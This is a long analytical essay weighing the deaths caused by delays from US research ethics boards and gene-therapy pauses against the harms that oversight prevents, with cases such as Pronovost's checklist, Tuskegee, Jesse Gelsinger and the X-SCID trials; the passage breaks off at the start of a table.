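Peter Pronovost, an intensive-care doctor at Johns Hopkins, reduced infections in his own unit with a short checklist for inserting tubes into large veins. Nurses made sure doctors followed it. He then introduced the method in intensive-care units across Michigan, and the Johns Hopkins board exempted the project from full review. In December 2006 Pronovost and colleagues reported that infection rates had fallen by up to two-thirds across 103 units.

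In November 2007 OHRP ruled that the project was research on human subjects and that the exemption had been a mistake. Johns Hopkins halted the research in Michigan. The surgeon Atul Gawande, who criticized the ruling in the *New York Times*, wrote that the university had also halted plans to extend the program to New Jersey and Rhode Island. OHRP closed the case in February 2008, saying that the Michigan hospitals could keep using the checklist and that the research would probably have qualified for expedited review without individual consent.

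Astral Codex Ten puts the delay at six months and says nobody knows how many people died because of it. The formal dispute lasted about three months. Gawande credited the Michigan program with saving more than 1,500 lives in its first 18 months, or about 80 a month. At that rate, a three-month stop would have led to about 250 deaths, but only if every unit in Michigan had gone back to its old habits. That is unlikely, because the units had used the checklist for years, the results had been published, and the research rules did not stop a hospital from using it as ordinary care. Any deaths are more likely to have occurred in the states where the program started late, and the length of the dispute is not enough to estimate how many.

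The other study concerned acute respiratory distress syndrome, in which the lungs fill with fluid and patients usually need a ventilator. A federally funded network of hospitals had already shown that gentler ventilation saved lives, and was now testing whether patients should receive more fluid or less. By mid-2002 the network had enrolled about 400 of the 1,000 patients it needed. Then two doctors argued that the earlier ventilator trial had been unethical because it compared high settings with low ones without testing those in between. According to Astral Codex Ten, OHRP demanded that the fluid trial stop while it investigated. A panel of scientists backed the researchers, but the trial restarted only after a second panel agreed, about a year after it had stopped.

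The same account attributes thousands of deaths to this delay, but the trial's results, which the network published in 2006, make that hard to defend. Within 60 days, 25.5% of the patients who got less fluid had died, compared with 28.4% of those who got more, a difference that could easily have been chance. About 190,000 Americans a year had this kind of lung injury, according to one estimate from the period. If the difference was real and every doctor had changed practice at once, a year's delay would have led to about 5,500 extra deaths. But the results were compatible with anything from about eight fewer deaths per 100 patients on less fluid to nearly three more. The trial did show that patients on less fluid came off the ventilator sooner, so a year's delay in learning that did some harm.

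### One board for many hospitals

Reformers have concentrated on repeated reviews of the same trial, the one area where Silberman and Kahn found the evidence good enough to justify action. When NIH announced its single-IRB rule, the agency's director, Collins (2016), said that separate reviews at each site add time but generally do not "meaningfully enhance protections for the participants". The rule took effect in January 2018. A similar requirement in the revised Common Rule was also in force by the time OHRP (2020) held a workshop on the subject.

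The National Cancer Institute had earlier set up a central board for its trials. According to Medical Xpress (2009), local review was about 34 days faster at hospitals that used the board, and each initial review took about six fewer hours of research staff time and cost $717 less. But the institute lost $55,000 a month on the arrangement.

In the nine heart trials, sites with a central board got approval in a median of 78 days, and sites with a local board in 165. The type of board may not explain the whole difference, because sites that use central boards seem to be quicker in general. Relias Media's *Challenging conventional wisdom that IRBs delay clinical trials* gives figures for one month in 2007 from Quintiles, a company that runs trials. Regulatory steps took 44 days at sites with a central board and 157 at sites with a local one. Contracts, which ethics boards don't negotiate, took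 28 days at the first group and 121 at the second.

The heart trials contain another hint of this. Between the earlier and later trials, the share of sites with a central board rose from about 20% to 59%, while the median wait at sites with a local board grew from 161 to 181 days. One likely reason is that the quicker sites had switched to central boards, leaving the slower ones with local boards.

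Supporters of the single-board rule often cite INVESTED, a trial that compared two flu vaccines in patients with heart disease. *Transitioning to the National Institutes of Health single institutional review board model* (Vardeny, Hernandez and colleagues, 2019) reports that 13 sites that handed review to an outside board got approval in 81 days on average, compared with 121 days at a single site that did not. The gap was smaller when compared with published averages for academic medical centers, which were 103 days. Outside review cost more than the estimates for local review, and only 47% of those involved said they were satisfied.

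Results elsewhere have been worse. Researchers compared five multicenter trials at the same six hospitals, some from before the change to a single board and some from after. The mean time for board review fell from 67 days to 24, but the total time to approval rose to between 111 and 123 days because the hospitals added steps of their own.

Other institutions have had the same problem. Sibilsky Enselman, Humfleet and Bashllari describe in *Commercial vs. Internal IRBs* how the University of Michigan's cancer center moved company-sponsored trials to central boards while the university's other committees kept their own reviews. Some INVESTED sites formally gave up their ethics review and then did parts of it anyway. NIH had supported a standard agreement, SMART IRB, so that hospitals wouldn't have to negotiate each handover of review separately. But *Factors Associated with IRB Review Time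 in a Non-Federally Funded Study* found that, in a privately funded study with 85 sites, approval took longest at the sites that used the agreement.

Central review can even be slower than local review. In one international study, hospitals that needed only their own committee's approval got it in a median of 50 days, while those under some form of central review took 138. The slowest group took 189 days. In their system, central approval did not cover every hospital, and the others had to seek their own.

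Astral Codex Ten, which is critical of ethics boards, calls the revised Common Rule's wider exemptions for low-risk research helpful. How much time they save depends on how quickly someone confirms that a study is exempt. Boston University now takes about a week to do this. An institution that takes as long as the VA hospital once did could exempt far more studies and still keep researchers waiting for months.

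### Choosing a board, and the 2026 plan

IFP would go further and let federally funded researchers take their studies to any board that meets federal standards. Their university could refuse to host a study only on narrow grounds, such as missing equipment or an untrained investigator. Universities would also have to stop paying for their boards out of general overhead, so that researchers could see what each board costs. Companies already have much of this freedom to choose, and independent boards' share of investigational drug research rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021.

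A board that competes for customers might go easy on them. IFP argues that independent boards follow the same federal rules and would lose their business if they failed an audit. It adds that university boards also have conflicts of interest, since universities profit from the grants their researchers win. Both points are fair, but neither shows that faster boards protect people as well as slower ones. GAO found that neither OHRP nor FDA had assessed how well any board protects participants.

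The single-board rules still don't cover privately funded trials, so dozens of hospitals may each review the same study plan. FDA proposed to change this in 2022, but the requirement was not final as of June 2026, when HHS described the agency as "considering rulemaking" in its Operation TrialBlazer plan.

The plan also identifies a delay that would be easy to remove. Some boards do not start reviewing a trial until FDA finishes its 30-day review of the drug. If they started at the same time as FDA, a trial could begin up to a month earlier with the same checks.

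HHS cites a single article for its estimate that board approval, contracts and other requirements take up to 13 months. That figure describes bad cases. In the heart trials, the median site had both its approval and its contract after 171 days, and three-quarters of the sites had enrolled a patient within 350 days.

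## Do ethics boards prevent harm?

Nobody has measured how much harm American ethics boards prevent. Healthy volunteers seldom die in research, but they seldom died in the early 1970s either, and boards had approved the best-known trials that went wrong. The largest benefit anyone has estimated is indirect. One study suggests that the Tuskegee scandal led Black men to avoid doctors and shortened their lives, so preventing another such scandal could save more lives than boards save by protecting research subjects.

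### What federal inspectors check

In 2023 GAO reported that neither OHRP nor FDA had assessed how well boards protect people. Both agencies inspect boards for compliance with the regulations, but they inspect few. OHRP aimed for three or four routine inspections a year, and FDA averaged 133 a year between 2010 and 2021. At those rates, FDA would need about 17 years to inspect each of the country's roughly 2,300 boards once, and OHRP would need more than 500 years.

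A board can also pass an inspection and still approve bad research, as the foundation Arnold Ventures points out in *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight*. Inspectors can tell from the minutes whether enough members attended, but they will find it much harder to judge whether the board was right to call a study's risks "reasonable", because the regulations don't define the word.

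In 2009 GAO investigators tested the judgment of three independent ethics boards by sending them a trial plan for a fictitious medical device, a gel for surgeons to pour into the abdomen after an operation. Two boards rejected the plan and one approved it. After GAO revealed the test, the board that had approved the plan agreed to take no new FDA-regulated studies, and it later closed. GAO also registered a fictitious board with OHRP. HHS officials said they did not check whether registrations were factual and did not think doing so was worthwhile.

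Three boards are too few to estimate a failure rate from, but the two refusals are rare direct evidence of boards stopping something dangerous. The approval counts against IFP's proposal to let researchers choose their own board, since a researcher with a bad plan would need to find only one lenient board.

GAO made four recommendations in 2023 and still listed all of them as open in 2026, two of them partly addressed. FDA had made the most progress. It calculated that inspecting every board once in five years would take more than 300 inspections a year, three times as many as it was doing. It also found that independent boards reviewed about half of the research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it had recently inspected. It now plans to inspect each independent board at least every five years.

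Work on measuring the protection ethics boards provide to research participants has mostly stalled. A federal advisory committee, SACHRP (2023), told the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) that inspections, accreditation and staff training are only proxies for how well a board works, and asked for grants to develop better measures. In October 2024 OHRP and the FDA held a webinar, *On Differing Approaches to Measuring and Ensuring IRB Effectiveness*, at which an FDA official said that no validated measures exist. HHS dissolved the committee in March 2025. That spring OHRP shrank to about 10 staff, compared with about 40 at full strength, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen. In July HHS dismissed OHRP's director, Molly Klote, who had just arranged funding for a new staff member to study the revised Common Rule (Defino 2025, *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched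 to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule*).

HHS now wants to exempt more low-risk research from review. It acknowledges in its regulatory agenda that some studies would get less oversight, as Avi Blizovsky (2026) noted in the Israeli science site Hayadan. The trade-off may be sensible, but HHS has no measure of how much protection participants would lose.

### Why prevented harm is hard to count

When a board makes a researcher lower a dose, nobody learns whether the higher dose would have hurt anyone. Some dangerous studies never reach a board because the researcher expects a refusal. There is also no control group, because researchers with federal funding can't skip review. The years before 1974 don't provide one either, since many researchers already faced committee review under the 1966 policy.

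Even the harms that do occur are hard to count, because no system records how often research injures people (Rosenfeld 2020, *Managing What You Can't Measure*). If one did, it would still be a poor guide to any single board, since serious injuries are so rare that most boards would look safe whatever they did. At the 2024 webinar, the philosopher Luke Gelinas argued that volunteers can be harmed after an excellent review, through bad luck or a careless research team, and can escape harm after a terrible one. Gelinas chairs boards at Advarra, one of the two companies that dominate commercial review, so he has an interest in the matter, but his argument is sound.

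Researchers have therefore studied what they can measure. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) collected 198 articles on ethics review. Sixteen discussed the quality or effectiveness of boards' decisions, and none gave a measurable definition of either. When asked in interviews to name the core elements of a good board, board directors talked about efficiency, staff qualifications and compliance. According to Relias Media, they did not mention protecting participants.

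Holly Fernandez Lynch, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, supports ethics boards, but in *Defining and Advancing IRB Quality & Effectiveness* (2024) she calls them a burdensome policy that has "never been subjected to efficacy testing". Official reports in 1998, 2001 and 2011 called for ways to measure the boards' performance, as did the US Government Accountability Office in 2023.

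Researchers could properly test whether ethics boards prevent harm. In *Some reflections on evaluating institutional review board effectiveness*, Resnik (2015) proposed randomized trials that would record what happens to research subjects. Leaving risky studies unreviewed would be indefensible, but an institution could randomly assign low-risk studies to lighter or fuller review. Serious injuries are so rare in low-risk studies that the trial would have to track smaller problems, such as lost privacy or subjects not understanding what they consented to. For risky studies, the government could repeat GAO's undercover test by sending several hundred boards study plans that contain deliberate flaws of known seriousness.

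### What AEREO wants to measure

Fernandez Lynch co-chairs the Consortium to Advance Effective Research Ethics Oversight (AEREO), a group that studies whether ethics boards work. In *Effectiveness vs Efficiency*, AEREO points out that review times don't measure any of the outcomes it thinks boards should achieve: protected participants, justice in research, a culture of ethical concern, public trust, and research that is valid and useful.

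AEREO's more concrete *Recommendations* call for institutions to check whether participants understood what they agreed to, ask them what taking part was like, and investigate whether each injury was avoidable. AEREO also wants boards to keep summaries of past decisions so that they treat similar studies alike.

Fernandez Lynch would judge boards roughly as courts judge doctors accused of malpractice, by asking whether a decision was reasonable given what the board knew. This deals with the problem of luck that Gelinas raised. But a board could make only reasonable decisions and still prevent almost no harm, if the researchers it reviews would have been careful anyway.

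The most useful study is still only planned. AEREO's *Current Projects* (2026) lists a plan to study "catches", the problems a board spots that could have hurt participants. Defenders of boards could then weigh the number of catches against the delays. Converting that number into lives saved would still require estimating how likely each problem was to hurt someone, and whether the researcher, the hospital or the FDA would have noticed it anyway.

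### How often volunteers come to harm

Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues (2015) looked at 394 phase 1 trials that Pfizer ran on healthy volunteers. Among about 11,000 people who took the study drugs, they counted 34 serious adverse events, or one for every 325 people, and no deaths.

Early cancer trials are far more dangerous. Dai Chihara and colleagues (2022) studied almost 14,000 patients in phase 1 trials that the National Cancer Institute sponsored between 2000 and 2019. Most of these patients had run out of standard treatments. The trial treatments killed about 0.7% of them, or nearly 100 people. Tumors shrank substantially in 10% of patients in the early years and 18% in the later ones.

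Boards had reviewed all of these trials, so the figures can't show what would have happened without review. The closest thing to a baseline is a telephone survey that Philippe Cardon and colleagues published in 1976, covering 133,000 research subjects over the previous three years. In studies that were not meant to treat the subjects, investigators reported no deaths and one permanent disability among about 93,000 people. In studies of treatments, they reported 43 deaths among about 39,000, mostly of cancer patients on chemotherapy.

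The investigators were reporting on their own work, and many already answered to a committee under the 1966 policy. Still, they reported so few deaths among healthy volunteers that modern boards, with their much larger staffs, are unlikely to prevent many.

### Trials that boards approved

In 1996 Nicole Wan, a 19-year-old student at the University of Rochester, volunteered for a study that collected cells from the lungs. Doctors gave her too much lidocaine while numbing her airway, then sent her home. She died two days later. The ethics board had approved a plan that set no upper limit on the lidocaine dose, and the researchers had increased the drug's concentration without asking the board.

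Ellen Roche, a volunteer in a study at Johns Hopkins, died in 2001 after inhaling hexamethonium, an old blood-pressure drug that the FDA had not approved for inhaling. The investigator's literature search had missed reports from the 1950s that linked the drug to lung damage, and the ethics board did not ask for better evidence of safety. An earlier volunteer had developed a cough, which the investigator did not report promptly.

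In London in 2006, six healthy men received TGN1412, an antibody that no human had taken before. Britain's drug regulator and an ethics committee had approved the trial. The staff dosed the men about ten minutes apart, so all six had received the drug before the first became violently ill. They all survived, though each suffered organ failure and one lost his toes and parts of his fingers. An expert group later recommended giving a new drug of this kind to one person first and then waiting. Neither the regulator nor the committee had required this precaution, which would have spared five of the six men.

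A board had also approved the gene therapy trial in which Jesse Gelsinger died in 1999. These cases show that approval doesn't make a trial safe. They are weak evidence of how often boards succeed, because a trial that a board made safer doesn't become famous. But boards exist to find flaws like a missing dose limit or a ten-minute gap between volunteers. Lidz and colleagues found that American boards attend to consent forms more consistently than to risks. British committees may look harder at the science. Emma Angell and colleagues (2008) read committees' letters about 141 applications and found scientific questions in about three-quarters of them.

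Federal overseers sometimes find that a board has failed. In 2021 OHRP learned that a participant in a depression trial at the New York State Psychiatric Institute had died by suicide. Its investigators found problems across the institution, including in how the board reviewed studies, and OHRP halted all HHS-funded clinical research there. The case took up 60 to 70% of the compliance division's time, according to a 2026 news report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, and the office then lost most of its staff.

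### What Tuskegee did to trust

The best quantitative case for oversight comes from *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men* (2018), by the economists Marcella Alsan and Marianne Wanamaker. They studied what happened after the press exposed the Tuskegee syphilis study in 1972. They expected the news to matter most to people who resembled the victims and lived near them, so they compared older Black men with Black women and with white people, before and after 1972, at different distances from Tuskegee.

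After the Tuskegee syphilis study became public, older Black men living closer to Tuskegee saw doctors less often and died at higher rates, relative to other groups. Alsan and Wanamaker estimated that life expectancy at age 45 fell by up to 1.5 years for Black men, which would account for about 35% of the gap between Black and white men in 1980.

This loss is far larger than those from the delays in the previous sections. The United States had more than two million Black men over 45 at the time. If they lost half a year each on average, a third of the top estimate, they lost about a million years of life in total. The central ISIS-2 estimate of 6,600 deaths comes to perhaps 66,000 years, if each person who died lost ten years. On these rough figures, ethics boards would make up for a delay like the one in ISIS-2 if they lowered the chance of one such scandal by seven percentage points.

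The estimate relies on comparing people by their distance from Tuskegee. Anything else that made life worse for older Black men around Alabama after 1972, and spared women and white people, would look like an effect of the disclosure. The South was changing fast in those years, as hospitals desegregated and people moved away. Surveys have also produced different results. Dwayne Brandon and colleagues (2005) surveyed adults in Baltimore and found that Black respondents trusted medicine less than white respondents did, but that knowing about Tuskegee did not explain the difference. That survey came three decades after the disclosure, so it doesn't rule out a strong reaction in 1972.

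A larger difficulty is that Alsan and Wanamaker measured the harm done by a scandal, and a board can take credit for avoiding that harm only if it prevents the scandal. Review failed at Tuskegee. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the Public Health Service, complained about the study for six years, and the expert panel that considered it in 1969 let it continue. It ended because Buxtun went to the press. A modern board would surely reject such a study, but so would most hospitals, journals and doctors now.

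Boards also don't seem to build much trust simply by existing. In a joint statement, *The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP)* (2025), four groups that work on research oversight (AEREO, PRIM&R, AAHRPP and CARE-Q) defended OHRP but conceded that most Americans have never heard of it.

### Testing Whitney's estimate

Simon Whitney, who helped devise the ISIS-2 calculation, argues that the stricter rules since 1998 prevent fewer than ten deaths a decade and cause tens of thousands. According to Astral Codex Ten, he estimated the benefit by searching for people who had died unexpectedly in research over the past 25 years. He found five, and he found no good evidence that such deaths had been more common before 1998.

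That search counts deaths that happened despite the rules, so it isn't a direct measure of how many deaths the rules prevented. The comparison with earlier years is more relevant, but the numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion. If ten people had died in the 25 years before 1998 and five in the 25 years after, chance could easily explain the difference.

The count of five also includes only deaths that made the news. Reporters seldom hear about it when a patient with advanced cancer dies of an experimental drug, yet the National Cancer Institute's phase 1 trials alone had nearly 100 such deaths in 20 years. If that number would have been a tenth higher without boards' questions about doses and eligibility, boards prevented about five deaths a decade in those trials. Across all of medicine, they could plausibly prevent dozens or hundreds. The part due to the stricter rules after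 1998 would be smaller, and Whitney may be right that it is tiny.

ISIS-2 recruited its patients between 1985 and 1987, in the middle of the period that Whitney regards as a golden age for ethics boards, so the 1998 crackdown did not cause any harm from its American consent form. The two halted studies described earlier did come after the crackdown, but neither provides a reliable estimate of deaths in the thousands.

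Delays from board review don't easily account for tens of thousands of deaths either. If each delay lasted three weeks, boards would have to delay 35 trials as important as ISIS-2 every decade to cause 20,000 deaths. Longer delays, slow recruitment and abandoned studies would all add deaths, but nobody has measured how many.

The Australian estimate of one cancer death in 600 gives another check on Whitney's "tens of thousands" of deaths a decade. The United States has roughly 600,000 cancer deaths a year, so the same rate gives 1,000 deaths a year, or 10,000 a decade. Applying the rate to all American deaths gives about 5,000 a year, which would fit Whitney's figure. But the Australian estimate was probably too high, and applying it to all deaths assumes that research is reducing deaths from car crashes and old age as fast as deaths from cancer. The estimate also measures deaths from having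 ethics review at all, rather than from making it stricter.

The Astral Codex Ten review guesses, with low confidence, that research delays due to boards kill between 10,000 and 100,000 Americans a year. Even the low end is twice the generous figure above. The guess relies partly on the claim that boards blocked trials that would have deliberately infected volunteers with Covid to test vaccines. But the review names no board that refused such a trial, and a British ethics committee approved a Covid infection study in February 2021.

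The financial cost is less speculative. The same review estimates it at about $1.6 billion a year, nearly all of it in added costs to studies rather than the boards' own budgets. Federal agencies typically value preventing one death at about $13 million, so boards would have to prevent about 120 deaths a year, or an equivalent amount of other harm, to justify the financial cost alone.

Whitney is probably right that delay causes more deaths than boards directly prevent among research subjects, because a useful treatment can reach millions of people while a trial enrolls hundreds or thousands. His figures don't establish how large the difference is. They also omit any scandals that boards prevented, and if Alsan and Wanamaker are even partly right, preventing one scandal could save enough lives to outweigh those lost to delay.

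### What a death count leaves out

Defenders of ethics review also count violations of patients' rights as well as deaths. In 1963 the cancer researcher Chester Southam had live cancer cells injected into 22 elderly patients at a Brooklyn hospital without telling them what the cells were. As far as anyone knows, none of them got cancer from the injections. A count of deaths would therefore leave this experiment out, even though it denied the patients their right to refuse.

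Astral Codex Ten's account of Willowbrook has the same gap. It says that infecting the children did them no harm and led to better protection for staff. Even if that were true, most people would still object to giving a disabled child hepatitis to benefit adults.

The philosopher Hans Jonas, who influenced the early rules, held an extreme version of this view. He thought that society could survive its diseases but not the violation of even a small minority's rights, and he called progress "an optional goal". Fernandez Lynch makes the more modest claim that a board promises that research will be ethically acceptable, not that nobody will be hurt.

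Critics can accept a right to consent and still object to the long forms that boards use to protect it. The right to refuse an experiment also doesn't justify delaying a harmless survey by three months. Patients who need the results of research have interests too, though most people think experimenting on someone without permission is worse than finding a cure late.

Whitney would keep the boards. He wants to return to something like the system before 1998, with shorter consent forms, little or no written consent for research without risk, and federal intervention only when an institution is failing badly. Those rules would still forbid Southam's experiment.

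## Did pauses in gene therapy cost patients more than they saved?

The temporary pauses probably did patients little harm. In 1974 scientists stopped some genetic engineering experiments for seven months, which delayed few treatments, if any. Later, regulators paused gene therapy trials after a teenager died and several children developed leukemia. Those pauses may have led to a handful of deaths, but gene therapy helped so few people before the 2010s mainly because the viruses used to carry the genes weren't good enough yet. Open-ended bans on editing embryos have also affected few families so far, but some of the bans include no process for lifting them when the science improves.

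### The 1974 moratorium

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have joined from different sources. By 1973 biologists could put foreign genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and let it copy them. The Stanford biochemist Paul Berg had already put off an experiment of this kind with a monkey tumor virus because a colleague feared the bacteria might infect laboratory workers.

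The July 1974 letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues) asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One kind gave bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself, such as the small rings found in bacteria. The letter acknowledged that nobody had demonstrated any danger and that the pause would sacrifice some worthwhile research. To end the pause, it proposed that NIH set up a committee to write safety rules and that scientists hold an international meeting early the next year. Two of the eleven signers, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had pioneered the technique, so they had good reason to want a short pause.

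As far as anyone knows, all scientists complied with the pause. In February 1975 about 150 of them met at Asilomar, a conference center in California, and most agreed to resume the research. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) called for safeguards proportional to the estimated risk, strict at first and looser as evidence came in. A few experiments stayed off limits, including any that copied toxin genes.

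NIH turned this into guidelines in June 1976. They gave each type of experiment two ratings, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The first rating specified the laboratory's physical safeguards, from ordinary good practice (P1) to airlocks and exit showers (P4). The second specified how unlikely the bacteria had to be to survive outside the laboratory. At the middle level, no more than about one in 100 million could be expected to survive.

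NIH then relaxed the rules in steps, listed in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982). A revision in December 1978 added a procedure for further changes. In January 1980, NIH lowered the requirements for many experiments with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which about 80% of studies used. In July 1981, it exempted work with that strain. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, proposed in 1981 to make the guidelines voluntary, but NIH's committee kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

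The moratorium lasted seven months, but some researchers waited longer. The Asilomar rules allowed work on mammalian genes only with specially weakened bacteria and vectors, which were still under development. (A vector carries a gene into a cell and is often a virus or a ring of bacterial DNA.) Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* describes a case at UCSF. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich copied the rat insulin gene using a vector that NIH's committee had approved but its director had not yet certified. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria and spent about two months repeating the work with a certified vector, which turned out to be less safe than the uncertified one.

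Soon afterwards, in 1978, scientists working with Genentech made human insulin in bacteria. They used a gene built from chemicals, which faced lighter restrictions than natural human DNA. In 1982 this insulin became the first medicine made by gene splicing to win FDA approval. Patients already had insulin from pigs and cattle that worked well, so getting the human version a few months earlier would have saved few lives.

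Doctors used to extract growth hormone from the brains of corpses, and some of the children who received it later died of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain infection. FDA approved a version made in bacteria in 1985. An earlier replacement would probably not have saved the Americans who caught the disease, because they had started treatment before a new purification step was introduced in 1977.

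The moratorium didn't prevent any accidents either, since the bacteria proved harmless. Its defenders say that it reassured the public. Congress considered harsher measures. Cook-Deegan counts 16 bills, and some proposals would have stopped all recombinant DNA research pending a risk assessment. None passed. The scientists' restraint may have helped to defeat them, though the scientists' letter had done much to alarm people.

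### Jesse Gelsinger

In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without permission. He lost several grants and had to resign as head of his department. NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) later began to review experiments on people. The first authorized American trial of gene therapy began in 1990.

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 when he joined a trial at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999. He had a partial deficiency of ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC), an enzyme the liver needs to clear ammonia from the body. Complete deficiency usually kills in infancy. Gelsinger's case was mild, and he mostly controlled it with drugs and a low-protein diet, though a crisis in December 1998 had put him on a ventilator.

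Steinbrook's *The Gelsinger Case* describes the experiment and its aftermath. The researchers put a working OTC gene into an adenovirus, a type of cold virus, altered so that it couldn't multiply. They gave it to small groups of adults at six rising doses to find a safe dose, and did not expect it to help the participants. On September 13 Gelsinger became the eighteenth person in the trial and the second to receive the highest dose. The researchers infused about 38 trillion virus particles into the artery that feeds the liver. Within a day he was confused and jaundiced. His immune system had reacted violently to the virus, his organs failed, and he died on September 17.

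The researchers had warnings before they treated Gelsinger. Several monkeys had died after receiving about 17 times his dose, adjusted for weight, though monkeys given his dose had shown only minor liver damage. Some earlier volunteers had suffered liver toxicity so severe that the trial's plan required the researchers to stop. They continued and did not tell FDA promptly. On the day of the infusion, Gelsinger's liver was working too poorly for him to qualify for the trial. *Estate of Gelsinger v. Trustees of University of Pennsylvania* argues that the late reports kept FDA from being able to halt the trial before he was treated. Halting it then would very likely have saved his life.

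Review had also failed earlier. RAC, FDA and two ethics boards had all approved the trial. In 1995, some RAC members objected to using volunteers with mild disease and to infusing the virus directly into the liver, so the researchers agreed to put it into the bloodstream. FDA later asked them to go back to the liver, and nobody told RAC. The researchers had originally planned to treat dying newborns. Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist in the same department as the trial's sponsor, favored adults because they could decide for themselves, whereas the parents of a dying baby might agree to anything. His argument was reasonable, but following it meant exposing fairly healthy people to a risk with no prospect of benefit.

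The sponsor, James Wilson, and the university also had money at stake. Wilson directed the university's gene therapy institute and had helped found Genovo, a company with rights to his discoveries. Genovo gave the institute more than $4 million a year. Wilson and his family held 30% of the company, and the university held 3.2%. A university committee had examined the arrangement in 1995 and let Wilson keep his shares without voting rights. When another company agreed to buy Genovo in 2000, his stake was worth about $13.5 million. Wilson said money played no part in any clinical decision.

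IFP cites the case as a reason to let researchers use ethics boards outside their own university. An outside board would have had no stake in Genovo, but neither did RAC or FDA, and both approved the trial. The more serious failure came after approval, when reviewers didn't receive the safety reports they needed.

That problem extended well beyond Pennsylvania. After Gelsinger's death, NIH asked other gene therapy researchers for their records and received 691 reports of deaths and serious illnesses. Researchers had previously reported only 39 of them properly, according to the British charity Progress Educational Trust. Many of the patients were already dying, so the reports don't show how many the treatment harmed.

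In January 2000 the FDA stopped every trial at Wilson's institute, which closed two years later. The case also added to the federal crackdown on ethics boards. In 2005 the university and a partner hospital each paid the government just over $500,000, and Wilson accepted limits on his work with human subjects until 2010. None admitted wrongdoing. But the government did not stop the whole field. RAC advised that trials with adenoviruses should continue with more caution. In *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects in Gene Transfer Research* (2000), an NIH working group recommended that no patient enter a trial until RAC had finished reviewing it. At the time, researchers could start treating people before RAC had discussed the plan.

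### Twenty boys without immune systems

Gene therapy had its first clear success a few months after Gelsinger died, in boys with X-linked severe combined immunodeficiency (X-SCID). A fault in one gene leaves these boys with almost no defenses against infection, and without treatment they die as babies. A bone marrow transplant from a matched brother or sister usually cures them, but most have no such donor. At the time, perhaps three-quarters survived a half-matched transplant from a parent.

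Doctors in Paris, and soon after in London, took bone marrow cells from 20 boys, used a retrovirus to add the missing gene, and put the cells back. According to the review *IL2RG-related immunodeficiencies*, 18 are still alive and most gained lasting benefit. But *Immune Reconstitution After Gene Therapy Approaches* reports that six developed leukemia two to 14 years after treatment, and one died of it. A retrovirus inserts itself into a cell's DNA. In these six, it had landed near genes that can cause cancer, and a stretch of the virus that boosts nearby genes had switched them on.

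The Paris team stopped treating boys in 2002, after one developed leukemia. In January 2003, after a second case, the FDA put 27 American trials on hold because they used retroviruses in blood stem cells. The agency's advisers soon recommended letting X-SCID trials resume for children who had no suitable donor or whose transplant had failed. Britain let the London team continue case by case. The Paris team restarted in 2004 and stopped again after a third boy developed leukemia.

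Researchers then removed the booster from the virus. None of the first nine boys treated with the new version developed leukemia, according to *Viral Vectors in Gene Therapy* (2023), and doctors successfully treated another 44 with redesigned lentiviruses, a related family of viruses.

For X-SCID alone, stopping may have caused more deaths than it prevented. The two teams had treated about three boys a year. Even with the leukemias, 90% survived, against perhaps 75% with a half-matched transplant. About four years passed between the last boys treated with the old virus and the first treated with the new one. On these figures, 12 boys missed the treatment and about two of them died who would have survived with it. In return, three or four boys avoided leukemia, which most would have survived. But 20 patients are too few to be sure that the old treatment was better than a transplant.

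Regulators in 2003 also could not have known that the total would stop at six. Another trial shows how much worse it could have been. In 2006 doctors in Germany began treating Wiskott-Aldrich syndrome, another immune disease, with a similar retrovirus that also contained the booster. Seven of the ten children developed leukemia.

The FDA's hold was also broader than necessary. It covered trials for a third immune disease, adenosine deaminase (ADA) deficiency, in which the same kind of virus has proved much safer. A team in Milan kept treating ADA patients, and its therapy won European approval in 2016. The first known case of leukemia among its recipients came in 2020. Meanwhile, American children with the disease could take a replacement enzyme, so the hold probably caused few deaths.

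### Why the 2000s were slow

New gene therapy trials continued after Gelsinger's death, but their fast growth ended, and his death may well have been one reason. The *Journal of Gene Medicine*'s database lists about 115 new trials worldwide in 1999, about 95 in 2000, and roughly 80 to 120 a year for the rest of the decade. The timing of approvals does fit the common belief, stated in the title of Live Science's *A tragic gene therapy death that stalled the field for a decade*. Europe approved its first gene therapy in 2012, and the United States approved its first for an inherited disease in 2017.

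Most of the field was a long way from producing medicines. A 1995 review of NIH's spending on gene therapy found "significant problems" in every basic aspect of the field, including all existing vectors. In early 2000, 89% of the 372 trials registered with NIH were in phase 1. Drugs typically take about ten years to get from phase 1 to approval, so few of these treatments could have reached patients before about 2010, even if regulators had not paused any trials.

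Trials also kept failing for technical reasons. In 2004, *Gene Therapy's Fall and Rise (Again)* in The Scientist reported that a promising hemophilia trial had stopped because patients' immune systems reacted to both the new gene and the virus that carried it. Regulators had not caused that problem, and approving trials faster would not have fixed it.

Investors did lose interest. Shares in the company that bought Genovo collapsed, though so did most biotechnology shares after March 2000. Investment returned when treatments began to work. In 2013 bluebird bio, which uses lentiviral vectors, raised about $100 million on the stock market. Regulation had not loosened in the meantime, which suggests that investors had been waiting for better vectors.

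Wilson's career supports this explanation. After the sanctions shut him out of clinical trials, he turned to designing new vectors. His laboratory discovered AAV9, a harmless virus that now carries the gene in Zolgensma. FDA approved Zolgensma in 2019 to treat a muscle-wasting disease that often kills babies. Wilson might have found AAV9 without the sanctions, but they did not keep a leading researcher from the work the field most needed.

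If American holds had been the main obstacle, useful treatments should have reached patients elsewhere first. The table shows when they did.

| Treatment | Disease | First approval | Elsewhere |
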